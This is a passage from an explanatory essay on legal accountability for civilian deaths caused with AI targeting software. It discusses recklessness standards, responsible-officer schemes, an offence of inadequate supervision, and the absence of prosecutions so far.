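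Another reply is that responsibility is spread across many people in wars without AI too. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this happens. The person who estimates civilian casualties feels pressured by the commander, the commander relies on the estimate, and both can blame the intelligence. In 2015, an American aircrew mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it found that nobody had intended to attack a hospital.

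The example shows that software did not create the problem, but software can make it worse by adding people, such as labellers and developers, who each see only a small part of the process. It also lets an army repeat one mistake thousands of times.

Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, argues that accidents need not be crimes. A soldier who attacks a vehicle he believes to be an enemy tank is not a war criminal if it turns out to be a bus, and Heller sees no reason to treat an accident with an autonomous weapon differently. In his view, a gap in accountability matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. Bo replies that armies can use the word "mistake" to conceal systemic failures, and that nobody can make the comparison properly without statistics on human targeting errors.

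Heller is right that punishing honest and careful mistakes would be unfair and would do little to prevent them. But the colonel's decision was not an accident like that of the soldier in Heller's example, who was wrong about one vehicle. She knew how often the software was wrong, kept the cut-off and accepted the consequences. Treating both cases as accidents leaves out the kind of fault that target lists make most likely.

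Courts could also fill the gap by blaming the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which pilots still got most of the blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying. After a Tesla on Autopilot killed two people near Los Angeles in 2019, a court convicted the driver, who was supposed to be supervising the car. In a targeting case, the closest equivalent is the analyst, and if she were convicted, her replacement would still work under the 20-second rule.

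### Proposals to fill the gap

*A recklessness standard* would be the most direct change. States could amend the Rome Statute, or their own courts could apply the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading of Additional Protocol I where national law allows it. Recklessness concerns only unjustified risks, so the standard would not make every attack a crime, even though, as commanders may object, nearly every attack puts civilians at some risk. Bombing the driver was an unjustified risk because there was no good reason to do it before spending ten minutes finding out who he was.

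This proposal is weak because it reaches only people who are aware of the risk. According to the Asser Institute's summary of Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), even *dolus eventualis* may not be enough in most cases where people and machines work together, because automation changes what people perceive. In the driver's case, the analyst and the general did not know the error rate. A recklessness standard could even discourage armies from testing their software, since officers who never see the results cannot consciously disregard them. To avoid this, States would need to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, or punish the failure to test.

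*An assigned responsible officer* would address the division of knowledge. The army would name one person who must receive the test results, approve the cut-off and the time for review, and stop using the software if it becomes unreliable. That officer could not later say that only the engineers knew about the errors. But naming an officer does not give her a guilty mind, and it would be unjust to convict her of a war crime merely because her name was on a form. An army could also give the job to a junior officer who has no power to stop the software's use. The proposal is useful mainly as a source of evidence, and it would work best with a lower mental standard.

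A separate offence of inadequate supervision would avoid the need to prove that anyone intended to kill a civilian. The prosecutor would have to prove that an officer seriously failed in a duty to make sure the review worked, for example by ordering twenty seconds per name without finding out whether this caught any errors. Germany's code of international crimes has a similar offence, with up to five years in prison for a commander who intentionally fails to supervise subordinates properly and up to three for one who does so negligently. Like Article 28, the German offence depends on a subordinate committing a crime, so it would not cover the general, and an offence designed for target lists would have to drop this condition.

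This proposal fits the driver's case best of the three because it punishes the general for what she did wrong, without overstating her fault by calling her a murderer of civilians or ignoring it by treating the death as nobody's fault. However, prosecutors might use the lesser charge for officers who did intend to kill civilians. Military prosecutors might also hesitate to bring even this charge against a general whose methods their own government had approved.

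### Prosecutions so far

Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems, and no such prosecution appears to have become public by late November 2026. In November 2024, the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The allegations include that they are responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians in Gaza. The court did not mention targeting software in its public announcement, and said the prosecution's material had allowed it to make findings on only two such attacks.

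The lack of cases does not show that no crimes have taken place, because a prosecutor who must prove intent faces the same military secrecy that hinders claims against States. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this law is poorly suited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. Legislators can ask for some of the information a prosecutor would need without accusing anyone of a crime. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, propose questions for US defence officials about their use of AI in targeting and their protections against civilian harm.
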